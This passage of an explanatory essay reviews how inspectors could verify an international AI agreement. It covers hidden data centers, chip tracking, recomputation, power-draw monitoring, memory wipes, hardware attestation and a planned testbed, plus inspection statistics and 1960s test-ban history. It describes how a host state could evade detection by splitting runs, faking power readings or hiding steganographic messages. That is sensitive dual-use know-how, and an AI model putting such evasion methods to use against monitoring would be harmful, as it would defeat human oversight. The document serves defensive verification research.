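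A large training run usually needs thousands of accelerators that exchange data quickly, so the paper suggests dividing accelerators into pods of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones to everything outside. The slow connections could still carry a chatbot's answers but not the much larger volume of data that pods have to exchange during training. Inspectors could check the network equipment and watch it with cameras, without seeing any code. The restriction might also rule out permitted services that handle images or video.

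Without such a restriction, even an accurate report that each cluster is small offers limited assurance that no large training run is under way. Google has already trained a Gemini model across several data centers. The paper's example is 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each, which together would have the 100,000 that a large run might need. The paper argues that a state determined to cheat could easily afford to split the work, even if doing so made it 30% more expensive. *Verification for International AI Governance* also assumes that developers will be able to train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency, and concludes that small data centers would need checking too.

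In an exercise, the inspectors' verdict on capacity should therefore record the number of chips, their type and their connections separately. A team that counts the chips correctly but overlooks the link between two clusters has missed the violation. How the host uses the chips is a separate question, which inspectors cannot answer by counting them.

### A hidden hall and a hidden site

Inspectors know where the locked fifth hall is, so they can measure its power supply from outside and argue for access. If the host keeps its undeclared chips at an address it never reported, inspectors could visit every declared facility with unlimited access and find nothing wrong.

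*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how the outward signs of a data center fade as it gets smaller. The paper measures size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What an observer could see from outside |
|---:|---:|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on such a small building |
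| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | A 12-meter container with ordinary commercial air conditioning |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that observers could find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, mainly by satellite, and that detection gets much harder below that. Their threshold comes from one open-source project, whose image classifier recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that this evidence is thin and that intelligence agencies may do better. More importantly, their estimate assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building. If someone is, they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think hiding a site at the upper end of that range would be difficult.

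A host could go further and build a data center underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds this technically feasible for training runs on 100,000 H100-equivalents, but only under demanding conditions, and considers it much harder than other ways to evade a treaty. Large training runs currently need a lot of hands-on maintenance, which is very hard to do on the seabed. Satellites would probably detect the construction, but the finished site would be much harder to find. Underground sites are easier to maintain, and a host can disguise the digging as mining or civil engineering.

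Since buildings are so hard to find, investigators may do better to start with the chips. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, so an agreement could track new chips from the factory onward. Chips already sold are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

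*Introducing Plan A*, an essay about a proposed deal between the United States and China, includes a more optimistic estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Of 20.2 million chips, the missing 1.5% would be about 300,000, enough for three clusters of 100,000. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group describes substantial uncertainty about covert projects and different intuitions within the team. A million and 300,000 are both rough guesses, but either would be enough for a serious violation.

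A host could spread its missing chips over many small sites to avoid detection by satellite, but it would then need more people to keep the secret. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose governance team studies how to enforce a halt to AI development, argues in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* that such a network would require tens of thousands of separate nodes under the strict limits it has in mind. Technicians would have to visit each node for setup and maintenance, and MIRI argues that the host could never be sure that every technician would stay quiet. This is plausible for a network of that size, but less so for the 20 sites of 5,000 chips in the earlier example, which a much smaller and more carefully chosen staff could run.

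Testing the search for undeclared sites would need a different exercise, played mostly at desks. The control team could invent a country and plant traces of a hidden data center in its customs declarations, electricity records and satellite images. In some rounds there would be no data center to find. The searchers would have to name a location or report that they found nothing. If they named the right location, inspectors could request a visit there, and the host would then start moving its chips.

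## Hiding a large training run within permitted computing

Inspectors can correctly identify every accelerator in a building and still miss a forbidden training run, because the chips are legal and the forbidden computation took place weeks or months before the visit. If the host trained an unapproved model in the spring on accelerators it had declared for inference, the main trace left is the model itself, a few terabytes that would fit on a handful of disks.

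The host's records would show what the chips did in the spring, but they also contain many secrets. So researchers have been looking for more limited evidence that inspectors could check without reading the records. Most of their work so far consists of designs, simulations and bench tests.

### Three false accounts of a run

The host could declare training as inference. Inference uses only forward passes, in which input is run through the model's layers to produce an output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change the model's weights to reduce its errors, and then an update, which changes them. The host would do all three but report only the forward passes.

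A run can also be larger than declared. The host gets approval for a modest run, then continues it for longer than approved or starts a second one in the cluster's spare time. Signs of training don't help the inspectors detect this, because the host has already said that it is training.

Finally, the host could divide the run. Training can stop whenever the host saves a checkpoint, a copy of the unfinished model, and resume later or in another building, so one forbidden run might look like several permitted ones. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a version in which a developer rents chips from several cloud companies to stay under a reporting threshold at each.

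| False account | Protected information that would settle it | Limited evidence that might replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Training declared as inference | The code, job logs and customers' questions | A rerun of some declared inference; the pattern of the power draw |
| A run larger than declared | The training code and data, and job logs for every chip | A rerun of some training steps; total computing estimated from power use |
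| A run divided among periods or sites | The checkpoints from every job | Fingerprints of each job's starting and finished model; a record of traffic between sites |

The fingerprints in the last row are cryptographic hashes, short strings computed from a file. If one job starts with the model that another job produced, matching hashes would show this without revealing the model. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* includes an example rule that would require developers to commit to such hashes for all their checkpoints. But a host could easily prevent a match, because changing a single weight changes the whole hash. Inspectors would have to require every job to start from either random weights or a model already on record, and they would need a way to check this.

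### Recomputation

Recomputation means repeating a sample of a declared computation on trusted machines to check that it was what the host said. *A system overview* describes a version designed for rival governments:

1. While the cluster works, devices on its network cables capture the data passing through. The host stores this data, and the inspectors receive only signed hashes of it, so the host can't alter it later without being caught.
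2. Some time afterward, the inspectors pick computations at random from the record.
3. The host loads the original data for those computations into an isolated group of computers. These confirm that the data matches the hashes and run the computations again.
4. The isolated computers release only a result that both sides agreed on in advance, such as "match" or "no match."

Random sampling limits how much inspectors have to check, as it does with racks. If 1% of the records are false, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one false record. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports that about 40 people at a workshop initiated by the Future of Life Institute mostly agreed on a design of this general kind. Cankaya, who also wrote *A system overview*, described the development of technical demonstrations as still in its infancy. *Verification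 for International AI Governance* says that states could verify rules on data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort.

Small rounding differences complicate the comparison. Accelerators do many calculations in parallel, and adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the answer. If inspectors accept small mismatches as rounding, the host could modify its software and blame the resulting mismatches on the hardware. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that inspectors can check inference without allowing for such mismatches. It predicted the exact outputs of language models on four types of Nvidia accelerator, but inspectors have to know certain details of how the host ran the model. Methods for verifying training are less developed. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers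 and engineers, lists evidence about training, such as the amount of computing used, as a direction for future research.

A mismatch wouldn't prove that the host cheated, either. *A system overview* gives a stray cosmic ray and a bug in the checking software as innocent explanations. It recommends that the parties agree beforehand on how an investigation would escalate. It also recommends testing to find out what typical false positives look like. Rounds with a compliant host would be a good way to collect them.

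A more basic limitation of recomputation is that it can confirm that the declared work happened, but not that nothing else did. The host leaves hidden training out of the record from which inspectors draw their sample, so they could rerun everything in the record without finding a violation.

Baker and colleagues suggest closing this gap by checking that the declared work adds up to the site's total computing, as estimated from power use or other physical measurements. They also warn that a host might design code and data to pass a partial rerun, and they list tests for such forgeries among the unsolved research problems.

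### Network monitoring and memory wipes

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a schematic design for a gateway device through which all traffic in and out of a data center would pass. The device would hash and timestamp the traffic. If inspectors later asked, the host would have to show that its declared work accounts for what the device recorded.

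A gateway would probably be most useful against a run divided between sites, because checkpoints have to travel between them and a transfer of several terabytes is hard to explain as chatbot answers. It would be less useful against a run that stays in one building, because the training data could have arrived months earlier under another description, and the heavy traffic between chips during training doesn't cross the gateway. An employee could carry the finished model out on a disk, much as documents might have left the chemical plant in someone's car. *A system overview* therefore assumes that somebody continuously monitors who enters and leaves.

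The host could also hide information inside permitted traffic. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* cites earlier research on steganography, in which a host encodes a secret message in small variations in a model's outputs. The gateway would record those outputs as ordinary answers. An exact rerun could expose the altered outputs if they were in the sample.

Inspectors could instead require the host to regularly erase everything the cluster stores. A hidden training run would then lose its unfinished model unless the host had copied it elsewhere. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* explains how inspectors could confirm the erasure without trusting the host's equipment. They send the host a starting number from which it must compute enough data to fill all its memory, then ask for the contents of randomly chosen locations. The deadline for each answer is too short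 to recompute the data, so a host that answers correctly must have stored it, which leaves no space for a model.

Amodo Design tried the method on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer, and measured its speed on a server with Nvidia H200 accelerators. It estimated from those measurements that wiping one unit of a newer Nvidia system would take about 43 minutes, or more than 24 hours if the disks were wiped too. A daily 43-minute wipe would use about 3% of the host's computing time, but the host could still keep a checkpoint on the disks. Inspectors would have to find another way to control the disks or accept an interruption of more than a day for each wipe.

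### Power records: what kind of work

A training run uses electricity even if the host hides it. Inspectors can look for patterns in the power draw that distinguish training from inference. They can also try to estimate how much computing took place, though they are much worse at this.

GPUs already measure their own power draw, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari collected these readings once a second on nine GPU models and used them to build software that recognizes AI training. It was correct 98.2% of the time across all their data. Over five rounds, they then invented 20 families of disguises for training and improved the software in response. On the hardest types of disguise, which the software had not been trained on, its accuracy was between 43% and 87%. The same researchers designed both the disguises and the software, so an independent team might well find disguises they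 missed.

Their results also hold only if the host can't falsify the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that software under the host's control normally collects the readings. A host could invent them, much as the technicians at Oak Ridge did in 1967, or replay readings from a permitted job while running a forbidden one.

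Gargiulo and Kulp therefore clamped their own probe around the power cables of a single H200. Using five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy. They also tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. The most effective one mixed inference with a light form of training that updates only a small share of the weights. Software trained on the other three disguises detected this one between 48% and 88% of the time. Also checking for a brief dip in power during the update raised this to at least 98%. But they designed that check for a disguise they already knew about, so the detection rate for a new one would probably be lower.

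*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* presents software that learns only what permitted work looks like and flags everything else, so its developers don't have to anticipate disguises. In the bench test, it flagged at least 99.9% of the short windows of prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, typically within three seconds.

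The software raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If 10,000 GPUs each had such a monitor with the same false alarm rate, inspectors would get more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. They would need a rule for deciding which combinations of alarms to take seriously, and nobody knows how well the monitor would perform under that rule.

A host could also corrupt the method at the start by secretly running training while the inspectors record what permitted work looks like. The software would then learn to treat training as normal and might raise no alarm about the hidden run. An exercise should let the concealment team interfere with that recording, because this may be the host's best opportunity to hide the run.

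All this requires probes on at least a sample of the chips, and a host may not allow inspectors that close. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied what a single meter on the whole facility could detect. In a large training run, thousands of chips typically calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so the building's power draw rises and falls about once a second. In simulations, their method found at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false alarm rate. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so an honest facility would set off about three false alarms a day. To avoid this, they combine evidence from many periods before accusing anyone.

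Only one of the eight simulated disguises worked well. The host varied the amount of work between pauses so much that the rhythm became hard to follow. The strongest form of this disguise hid 13% of the simulated runs for a full day. In a separate experiment with a very small model, this disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to reach the same quality.

The method detects a rhythm rather than training itself, so some innocent jobs that run in regular batches would also trigger it. A host could also install batteries between the chips and the meter to smooth out the rhythm, and data centers may have such batteries anyway to protect the electricity grid. Nobody has yet tried the method on a real facility.

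### Power records: how much work

Estimating the amount of computing is harder because an operation doesn't use a fixed amount of energy. The amount depends on the precision of the numbers, their values and the chip's voltage, all of which the host controls. The host can do its declared work as efficiently as possible, let the inspectors believe that it was less efficient, and use the saved energy for hidden work. The metered total then matches what the inspectors expect.

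In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden work a power record could not rule out, even if the meter were perfect and the host could not tamper with it. They used measurements from Nvidia A100 chips and expressed the result as a fraction of the most work the machine could have done in that period at the declared precision.

| Assumption | Hidden work, as a share of the machine's capacity |
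|---|---:|
| Every unknown takes the value that helps the host most | 116% |
| A schedule the researchers designed to use the same energy as honest work | At least 41% |
| Inspectors have the most extra information and restrictions considered | 5.9% |

The top figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use less precise numbers, which the chip processes faster. It may also be unattainable, since a real schedule might not combine all the favorable values. The middle figure is more worrying because it comes from a specific schedule. To get down to 5.9%, inspectors need much more than a meter. For example, they must be able to rerun the declared work under the chip's original operating conditions, which brings back the need for recomputation.

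The calculation also assumes that the declared work really ran. If the host invents some of it, the host can use the energy attributed to that work for something else.

### Hardware attestation

In hardware attestation, the manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip. On request, the chip uses this key to sign a statement about its own state, which may include hashes of its basic software and of the program it is running. Inspectors check the signature with the manufacturer's public key, then compare the hashes with a list of approved software.

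Aarne (2025) explains in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* that this technology can already show that a chip is a genuine Nvidia product with current security updates, and can identify the code running in a protected part of the processor. Aarne wants to extend it to entire data centers, together with tamper-evident cameras and records of who entered. Aarne thinks governments can't yet require this or write it into an agreement because nobody has set precise enough standards.

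The inspectors have to trust the manufacturer and whoever manages its keys. That may be acceptable to a company's customers, but under a US–China agreement, Chinese inspectors would be relying on an American company to resist pressure from its own government. *AViD Workshop 2026* adds that current systems offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, and a host keeps its chips for years. It also describes these systems as typically impractical for large-scale training.

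Even a statement with a genuine signature shows the state of only one chip at one time, so the host could train between statements unless the agreement requires an unbroken series from every chip on the inventory. The hash identifies a program without revealing what it does, so somebody must examine the program beforehand.

### Lucid Computing's planned testbed

In most of the tests described so far, the same researchers built the detector and tried to evade it. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan to separate those roles. Lucid will install monitoring equipment on two servers with eight H100 accelerators each, inside a government-funded research institute that uses its clusters for real work. The institute will control the attacks and write the test plan, which Lucid will not review in advance. The two sides are to agree on publication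 rules before testing begins, and the results are to be published even if the equipment fails. The project is planned to last 18 months.

The equipment has to support claims about where the chips are, how the host uses them and which model they have loaded. It combines several of the methods above. A small device starts before the server, checks the server's basic software and signs the power readings. The processors provide attestation, and a special network card limits and records traffic. Another machine compares all this with the host's signed list of jobs and issues a receipt. The attackers will try, among other things, to fake the power readings and attestation, send data through covert channels and tamper with the hardware.

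Lucid has published these targets:

- an error of no more than 10% when it estimates computing from power use, measured against H100 benchmarks
- detection of any unauthorized move of the GPUs
- detection of network traffic above approved limits
- repair of every security flaw rated high or critical that the tests uncover

None of these is a detection rate for hidden training. The repair target also depends on how hard the attackers try, because a weak team would find few flaws and leave Lucid with little to fix. The results would be informative only if the institute reported what its attackers tried and which attacks succeeded before Lucid made repairs. It would also help if the attackers could practice on a copy of the equipment first. *A system overview* notes that a real attacker could rehearse in secret on a replica and use only the attacks that worked reliably.

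Lucid has a commercial interest in the outcome because it is developing location checks and power monitoring, and it hopes the testbed will produce a reference design for others to adopt. That makes the institute's independence and the promise to publish failures especially important. Lucid says the system is not treaty-grade. It acknowledges that 16 GPUs are not a frontier cluster, that nobody has solved the problem of scaling up to 100,000, and that the equipment can't check undeclared chips that don't have it installed.

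To explain why the testbed is needed, Lucid cites Amodo's assessment of the field. According to Lucid's summary, Amodo found significant progress on the algorithms for recomputation, but rated the security of the recomputation servers, the reliable installation of network taps, and physical security and audits "not on track." It also found that attempts to defeat recomputation had not started. Both companies build verification equipment and would benefit from more spending on it, but Amodo's assessment fits the published tests, which mostly concern single chips or small servers. Searches up to early December 2026 found no published results from the testbed.

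### What a 10% error could cover

Suppose a cluster has 10,000 accelerators, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and the host uses 40% of that capacity for 100 days. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the cluster performs

10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 100 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

If the inspectors' estimate is systematically off by 10%, the host could hide about 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations within the error, which is ten days of the cluster's work. This use of Lucid's target is only illustrative, because the company set it for benchmarks on H100s and has not claimed that it would hold for a cluster of 10,000 accelerators.

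This works only if the error is systematic. If each accelerator's reading were off by 10% in a random direction, independently of the others, the errors would almost cancel out, and the total for 10,000 accelerators would typically be off by only 0.1%. But every meter may share the same flaw, and a host that discovers the flaw can exploit it on every chip.

The significance of an error of 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations depends on the rule. If the rule capped training runs at 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a host could hide an entire forbidden run within the error, which is more than three times the cap. The error is only 3.5% of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the level above which a US executive order required developers to report training runs until the government rescinded it in January 2025. A host subject to a limit at that level could use the error to exceed it slightly, or could split a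 forbidden run across about 30 sites and hide one part at each.

A 10% error on benchmarks would also be a poor guide to the error when a host is trying to cheat. At full capacity, the cluster could perform 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 100 days. If the host could hide 41% of them, the share that Kimpson and colleagues hid on A100s, it could conceal about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, as many as in the entire declared run. Even 5.9% would be about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. These comparisons are rough because the chips and their workload would differ, but Lucid's attackers could usefully try to make the power estimate wrong by much more than 10%.

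Organizers are unlikely to rehearse this at full scale, because the run in the example takes 24 million accelerator-hours, which would cost $48 million at an assumed $2 an hour. A smaller exercise is affordable, but it could make some detection methods look worse than they are. Kimpson and colleagues measured a single A100 and found that the rhythm of training changed its power draw by only about 0.4%, because the large swings come from many chips pausing together. Inspectors using a building's power meter might therefore miss a run on 16 GPUs but detect one on 10,000.

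## Reading the scores: how much detection each disclosure buys

After a mock inspection, the control team has a detection rate, a false alarm rate and a measure of disclosure for each level of access it tried. The gap at each level is the share of violations that inspectors still miss, or one minus the detection rate. It means little without the other two numbers, because inspectors could eliminate it by accusing every host, and a host could probably eliminate it by showing them everything.

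No AI exercise has produced such figures, so the example here is the American test of 1967, which had four levels of access to real and fake nuclear weapons. The gap was 97% at the lowest level, A1, 60% at A2, 47% at A3 and 38% at A4.

### Why one accuracy figure misleads

The share of all calls that were correct rose from 48% at A1 to 80% at A4, but this figure can mislead as a summary because it depends on how many of the weapons are fake. The organizers chose to make 32 of the 72 weapons fake, or 44%. If equally skilled inspectors visited a host that faked only 10% of its weapons, their accuracy at A1 would be about 77%, because more of the weapons would be real and they are better at recognizing those, even though they would still miss 97% of the fakes.

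If 10% of the weapons were fake, someone who called every weapon real without inspecting any would be right 90% of the time. Inspectors at A3 would be right only 88% of the time, even though they would catch more than half of the fakes.

### What an accusation is worth

A government that hears an accusation needs to know how much more often inspectors accuse cheating hosts than honest ones. This is the likelihood ratio, the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate. At A4 it was 62% divided by 5%, or 12.4.

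If 100 of 1,000 weapons were fake, inspectors at A4 would call 62 of the fakes fake, but also 45 of the 900 real weapons. So 62 of their 107 accusations, or 58%, would be correct. Multiplying the odds gives the same answer. The odds that a weapon is fake start at 1 to 9, and an accusation multiplies them by 12.4, raising them to 12.4 to 9.

This table applies the method to all four levels, again assuming that 10% of the weapons are fake.

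| Access | Likelihood ratio of an accusation | Chance that a weapon called fake is fake | Chance that a weapon called real is fake |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A1 | 0.2 | 2% | 11% |
| A2 | 4 | 31% | 7% |
| A3 | 6.6 | 42% | 5% |
| A4 | 12.4 | 58% | 4% |

A ratio of 1 would mean that accusations carry no information. At A1 the ratio is below 1, so on these figures an accusation should make a government less suspicious. The inspectors were probably guessing and had bad luck. The published percentages fit 32 fakes and 40 real weapons judged at each level, though the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency gives a larger total of 720 calls, presumably because teams judged some weapons more than once. If the counts of 32 and 40 are right, the inspectors at A1 called seven weapons fake, and one of them was. Someone who picked seven of the 72 weapons at random would find at most one fake about one time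 in ten.

The ratio at A4 is also very sensitive to small changes, because a 5% false alarm rate would be two false alarms out of 40. One more false alarm would cut the ratio from about 12 to about 8, and one fewer would double it to 25.

Confirming that a weapon is real is harder than identifying a fake. At A4, even after inspectors have studied X-rays, a verdict of "real" lowers the chance that a weapon is fake only from 10% to 4%, or about one in 23.

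Judging inspectors by their likelihood ratio can reverse a ranking based on detection alone. In the paper exercise that followed the field test, laboratory specialists caught 23% of the fakes at A2, while the officers in the field had caught 40%. But the specialists called only 2% of the real weapons fake, compared with 10% for the officers, so their likelihood ratio was about 11.5 instead of 4. A government that has to justify its accusations in public might prefer the specialists, and one that mainly fears missing a fake might prefer the officers. The specialists' advantage is uncertain, though, because the 2% was apparently a single mistake in 50 calls. At A3 they made no false accusations, so their likelihood ratio can't be calculated, but 50 calls are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of several percent.

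### What each step in access cost

Access has to be useful enough to justify the secrets it reveals. The next table compares each step up in access with the extra secrets it exposed. The last column uses experts' scores for how valuable the information would be to a foreign country.

| Step | Extra fakes caught (percentage points) | Extra classified items exposed | Of these, from examining the weapons | Extra value of the information |
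|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A1 to A2 | 37 | 7 | 2 | 9.5 |
| A2 to A3 | 13 | 19 | 2 | 9.3 |
| A3 to A4 | 9 | 52 | 52 | 69.8 |

The step from A1 to A2, which opened the access doors and allowed a Geiger counter, raised detection by about five percentage points for every item the host exposed. With the X-rays at A4, the host exposed almost six items for each percentage point gained.

The middle step exposed 19 more items, but only two came from examining the weapons. The other 17 came from letting teams at A3 look into the boxes of explosives before workers burned them and see the leftover parts more closely. If this extra access did little to help teams spot fakes, the host could have withheld it and allowed only the photographs and radiation measurements on the weapons. Negotiators can miss this option if they treat an access level as a single package.

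Inspectors also don't notice every exposed item, so exposure isn't quite the same as disclosure. They recorded about 51% of the exposed items at the two lower levels and 61% at the two higher ones, where they could use Polaroid cameras.

Counting items treats them as equally valuable, which they aren't. The experts valued the 19 items added at A3 about the same as the far fewer items added at A2, partly because they scored only what inspectors could learn from the weapons. Scores also varied by specialty. Weapon designers tended to give high scores to design features, while intelligence specialists gave them to anything that might help an enemy build countermeasures. A few experts valued a complete weapon design so highly that they raised the average for full access.

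An AI company and its government might disagree in the same way about whether a customer's name matters more than a network diagram. The value of disclosed information can also change after the visit. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that a series of harmless-looking reports could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and that a rival could store the data and analyze it later with better tools. Observers who score disclosure on the day of the visit may therefore score it too low.

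The detection column has a different weakness, because it depends on which fakes the planners chose. If they had used only the practice bomb, which should fail at A2, radiation readings and X-rays would have added nothing. More access wouldn't have improved detection at all if the only fake had been the mock Hawk warhead, which should pass at every level. The 1967 figures therefore don't show in general how much each level of access improves detection, even for nuclear weapons. In an AI exercise, the control team could score each hiding method separately and compare the access levels on the method that works best for the host.

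### What ten catches out of ten can prove

Suppose the concealment team hides chips in ten rounds and the inspectors find them every time. The detection rate in the exercise is 100%, but the team might still evade detection fairly often in a longer series.

If the host's true success rate were 26%, the inspectors would have a 74% chance of winning each round and a 0.74<sup>10</sup>, or about 5%, chance of winning all ten. At any higher success rate, the chance of ten straight catches would be less than 5%, so 26% is the one-sided 95% upper bound. In general, after *n* catches and no misses, the bound is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

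| Violations, all caught | Host's success rate could still be as high as |
|---:|---:|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The first row matches the 18-visit design sketched earlier for a small data center, which has three visits with a violation under each access arrangement. Even if inspectors caught all three violations under an arrangement, that would not rule out the host being able to hide one most of the time.

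The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If inspectors also clear ten honest hosts out of ten, their false alarm rate could still be as high as 26%. The pessimistic values for both rates give a likelihood ratio of 74 divided by 26, or just under 3. If one host in ten cheats, an accusation from inspectors with these perfect scores might be right only about a quarter of the time.

All of these bounds assume that the rounds are independent. Ten rounds against the same concealment team are not, because the team may use the same trick each time, and if that trick has a flaw, the inspectors will catch it ten times for the same reason. In the extreme case, ten rounds provide only as much evidence as one, and the upper bound after a single catch is 95%.

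In the 1967 test, the 32 judgments of fakes at each level provide less evidence than 32 independent trials would, because they involved only four designs. The test's four batches were identical, and each type of weapon appeared more than once in a batch. When inspectors at A4 came to a second copy of a weapon, they checked whether its X-rays resembled those of the first and, if so, didn't repeat the full examination. A team that had misjudged the first copy would presumably misjudge the second as well. The inspectors also learned with practice, and one group averaged 26 minutes per weapon in its first batch and 16 in its second.

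More rounds against more teams would help, but they can't show how often inspectors would detect a method that nobody tried. The bound of 26% applies to hosts that choose from the same tricks, in the same proportions, with similar resources. The agency acknowledged that its laboratory tricks were unsophisticated compared with others a host could use. A control team can reduce this problem by letting several independent teams invent their own methods, though it can't calculate how much of the problem remains.

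### Would a 4% risk deter anyone?

A host may obey the rules even if inspectors would probably miss a violation. The agency used this argument to defend the 4% detection rate in its laboratory exercises, but it also concluded that a host could easily deceive inspectors in its own laboratory.

Whether a 4% risk of getting caught deters the host depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Suppose the host gains *G* from a violation if it isn't caught and loses *L* if it is. If the chance of getting caught is *p*, the host gains on average by cheating when (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*. At 4%, *L* has to be at least 24 times *G* to deter the host. At 62%, the detection rate at A4, about 0.6 times *G* is enough.

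Governments don't necessarily decide by average outcomes, and a cautious one might give up a large gain to avoid a small chance of disgrace. It also can't be sure that the risk is only 4%, since a failed instrument or a technician who talks could expose the violation. A 4% risk could therefore deter a government, but the agency had no evidence about how a real one would weigh it.

False alarms weaken deterrence further. If inspectors accuse honest hosts with probability *f*, and an accusation harms an honest host as much as a cheating one, then cheating adds only *p* − *f* to the chance of punishment. At A1 in 1967, inspectors judged 15% of the real weapons to be fake but only 3% of the fakes, so a host would have been safer presenting fakes. The false alarm rate in the laboratory exercises is unknown, but if inspectors had also questioned 4% of the honest operations, falsifying an operation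 would have added no risk.

The size of the penalty is even less certain for AI. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and don't say what response would deter a violation. Daley suggests tighter inspections or a temporary loss of access to markets. He also points out that if inspectors discover a forbidden training run after the host has finished and copied the model, their discovery provides information but comes too late to be a warning. The host then keeps its gain even if caught, so with a 62% detection rate and no false alarms, the penalty would have to be about 1.6 times the gain, instead of 0.6 times, to deter a violation.

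### Three inspections or seven

Even if an exercise were large enough to establish precisely that, for example, inspectors catch 80% of violations with 5% false alarms, someone would still have to decide whether 80% was enough. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this kind of decision when they negotiated over a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. By early 1963 they were asking for seven visits a year, and the Soviets were offering no more than three.

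In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) recalled that the United States had first insisted on between 12 and 20 inspections and had then come down to between eight and ten. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, replied that inspection was unnecessary and that he was offering two or three only to reach an agreement.

Daley argues that neither side got its number from a technical expert and that each number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept. This is mostly right, though technical evidence did influence the American number. At a hearing published in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Test Ban Negotiations and Disarmament* (1963), Adrian Fisher of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency said that better data had reduced the estimate of relevant Soviet tremors to about 170 a year. The estimate had been about two and a half times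 as high when the United States asked for 20 inspections. Reducing 20 by the same factor gives eight, close to the American number of seven. The new data could justify lowering the number, but it couldn't show that 20 had been the right number originally.

Fisher's staff sorted through a typical year of tremors and found 30 to 40 that they would consider most suspicious. Suppose there are 35, some of them secret nuclear tests, and inspectors choose at random which ones to inspect.

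| Secret tests among the 35 | Inspectors visit at least one, with three inspections | With seven inspections |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 9% | 20% |
| 6 | 44% | 77% |

Seven inspections are clearly better than three, although even a visit to the right place might not produce proof. The table can't show whether one secret test would matter, or whether a 44% chance of a visit would deter a government from conducting six.

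Secretary of State Dean Rusk described the administration's approach to the senators. Inspections had to deter cheating, and any undetected cheating had to be too small to upset the military balance. The United States also had to stay ready to resume testing in case the Soviets abandoned the treaty. Under the second condition, the acceptable detection rate depends on the size of the violation, so a government could tolerate poor odds of finding a small explosion if it would change little.

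Rusk also warned against bargaining over the number alone. A hundred inspections would provide no assurance if the two sides had not settled how to choose the sites, who would be on the teams and how large an area they could search. The same is true of a quota of visits to data centers, since seven visits that stop outside the locked hall may be worth less than one visit inside.

In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, suggested a way around the impasse. About three-quarters of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kuril Islands and Kamchatka, two remote areas where the Soviets had few military secrets. He suggested that the United States accept three inspections a year for the whole country and ask for two more that it could use only in the Kurils. He thought this would deter secret testing about as well as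 five inspections anywhere. Much like the first step in the 1967 table, the plan was meant to improve detection with little loss of secrecy. The Americans would gain inspections where most of the confusing earthquakes were. An unexplained tremor elsewhere would stand out, and they could use one of the other three inspections on it.

By then the number of inspections had become a test of loyalty in Washington. J. William Fulbright, who chaired the committee, complained that anyone who demanded more than a certain number was considered a good patriot and anyone who would accept fewer was considered "soft on communism." The two sides were also haggling over automatic seismic stations, known as "black boxes," on Soviet soil, and Fulbright admitted he didn't know whether the treaty needed three, ten or a hundred. Even Kennedy administration officials disagreed about how many they needed, according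 to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

In 1962 the Inspection Study Group, an American government panel, had called for field tests to find the minimum level of inspection that would support an agreement. It wanted to balance the cost of obtaining more information against the risk of having too little. Such tests could have told the negotiators what inspectors were likely to find on a visit, but the two governments would still have had to agree on how much risk to accept, and they never did. The treaty they signed in 1963 left out underground tests, and according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, this removed the need for on-site inspections.

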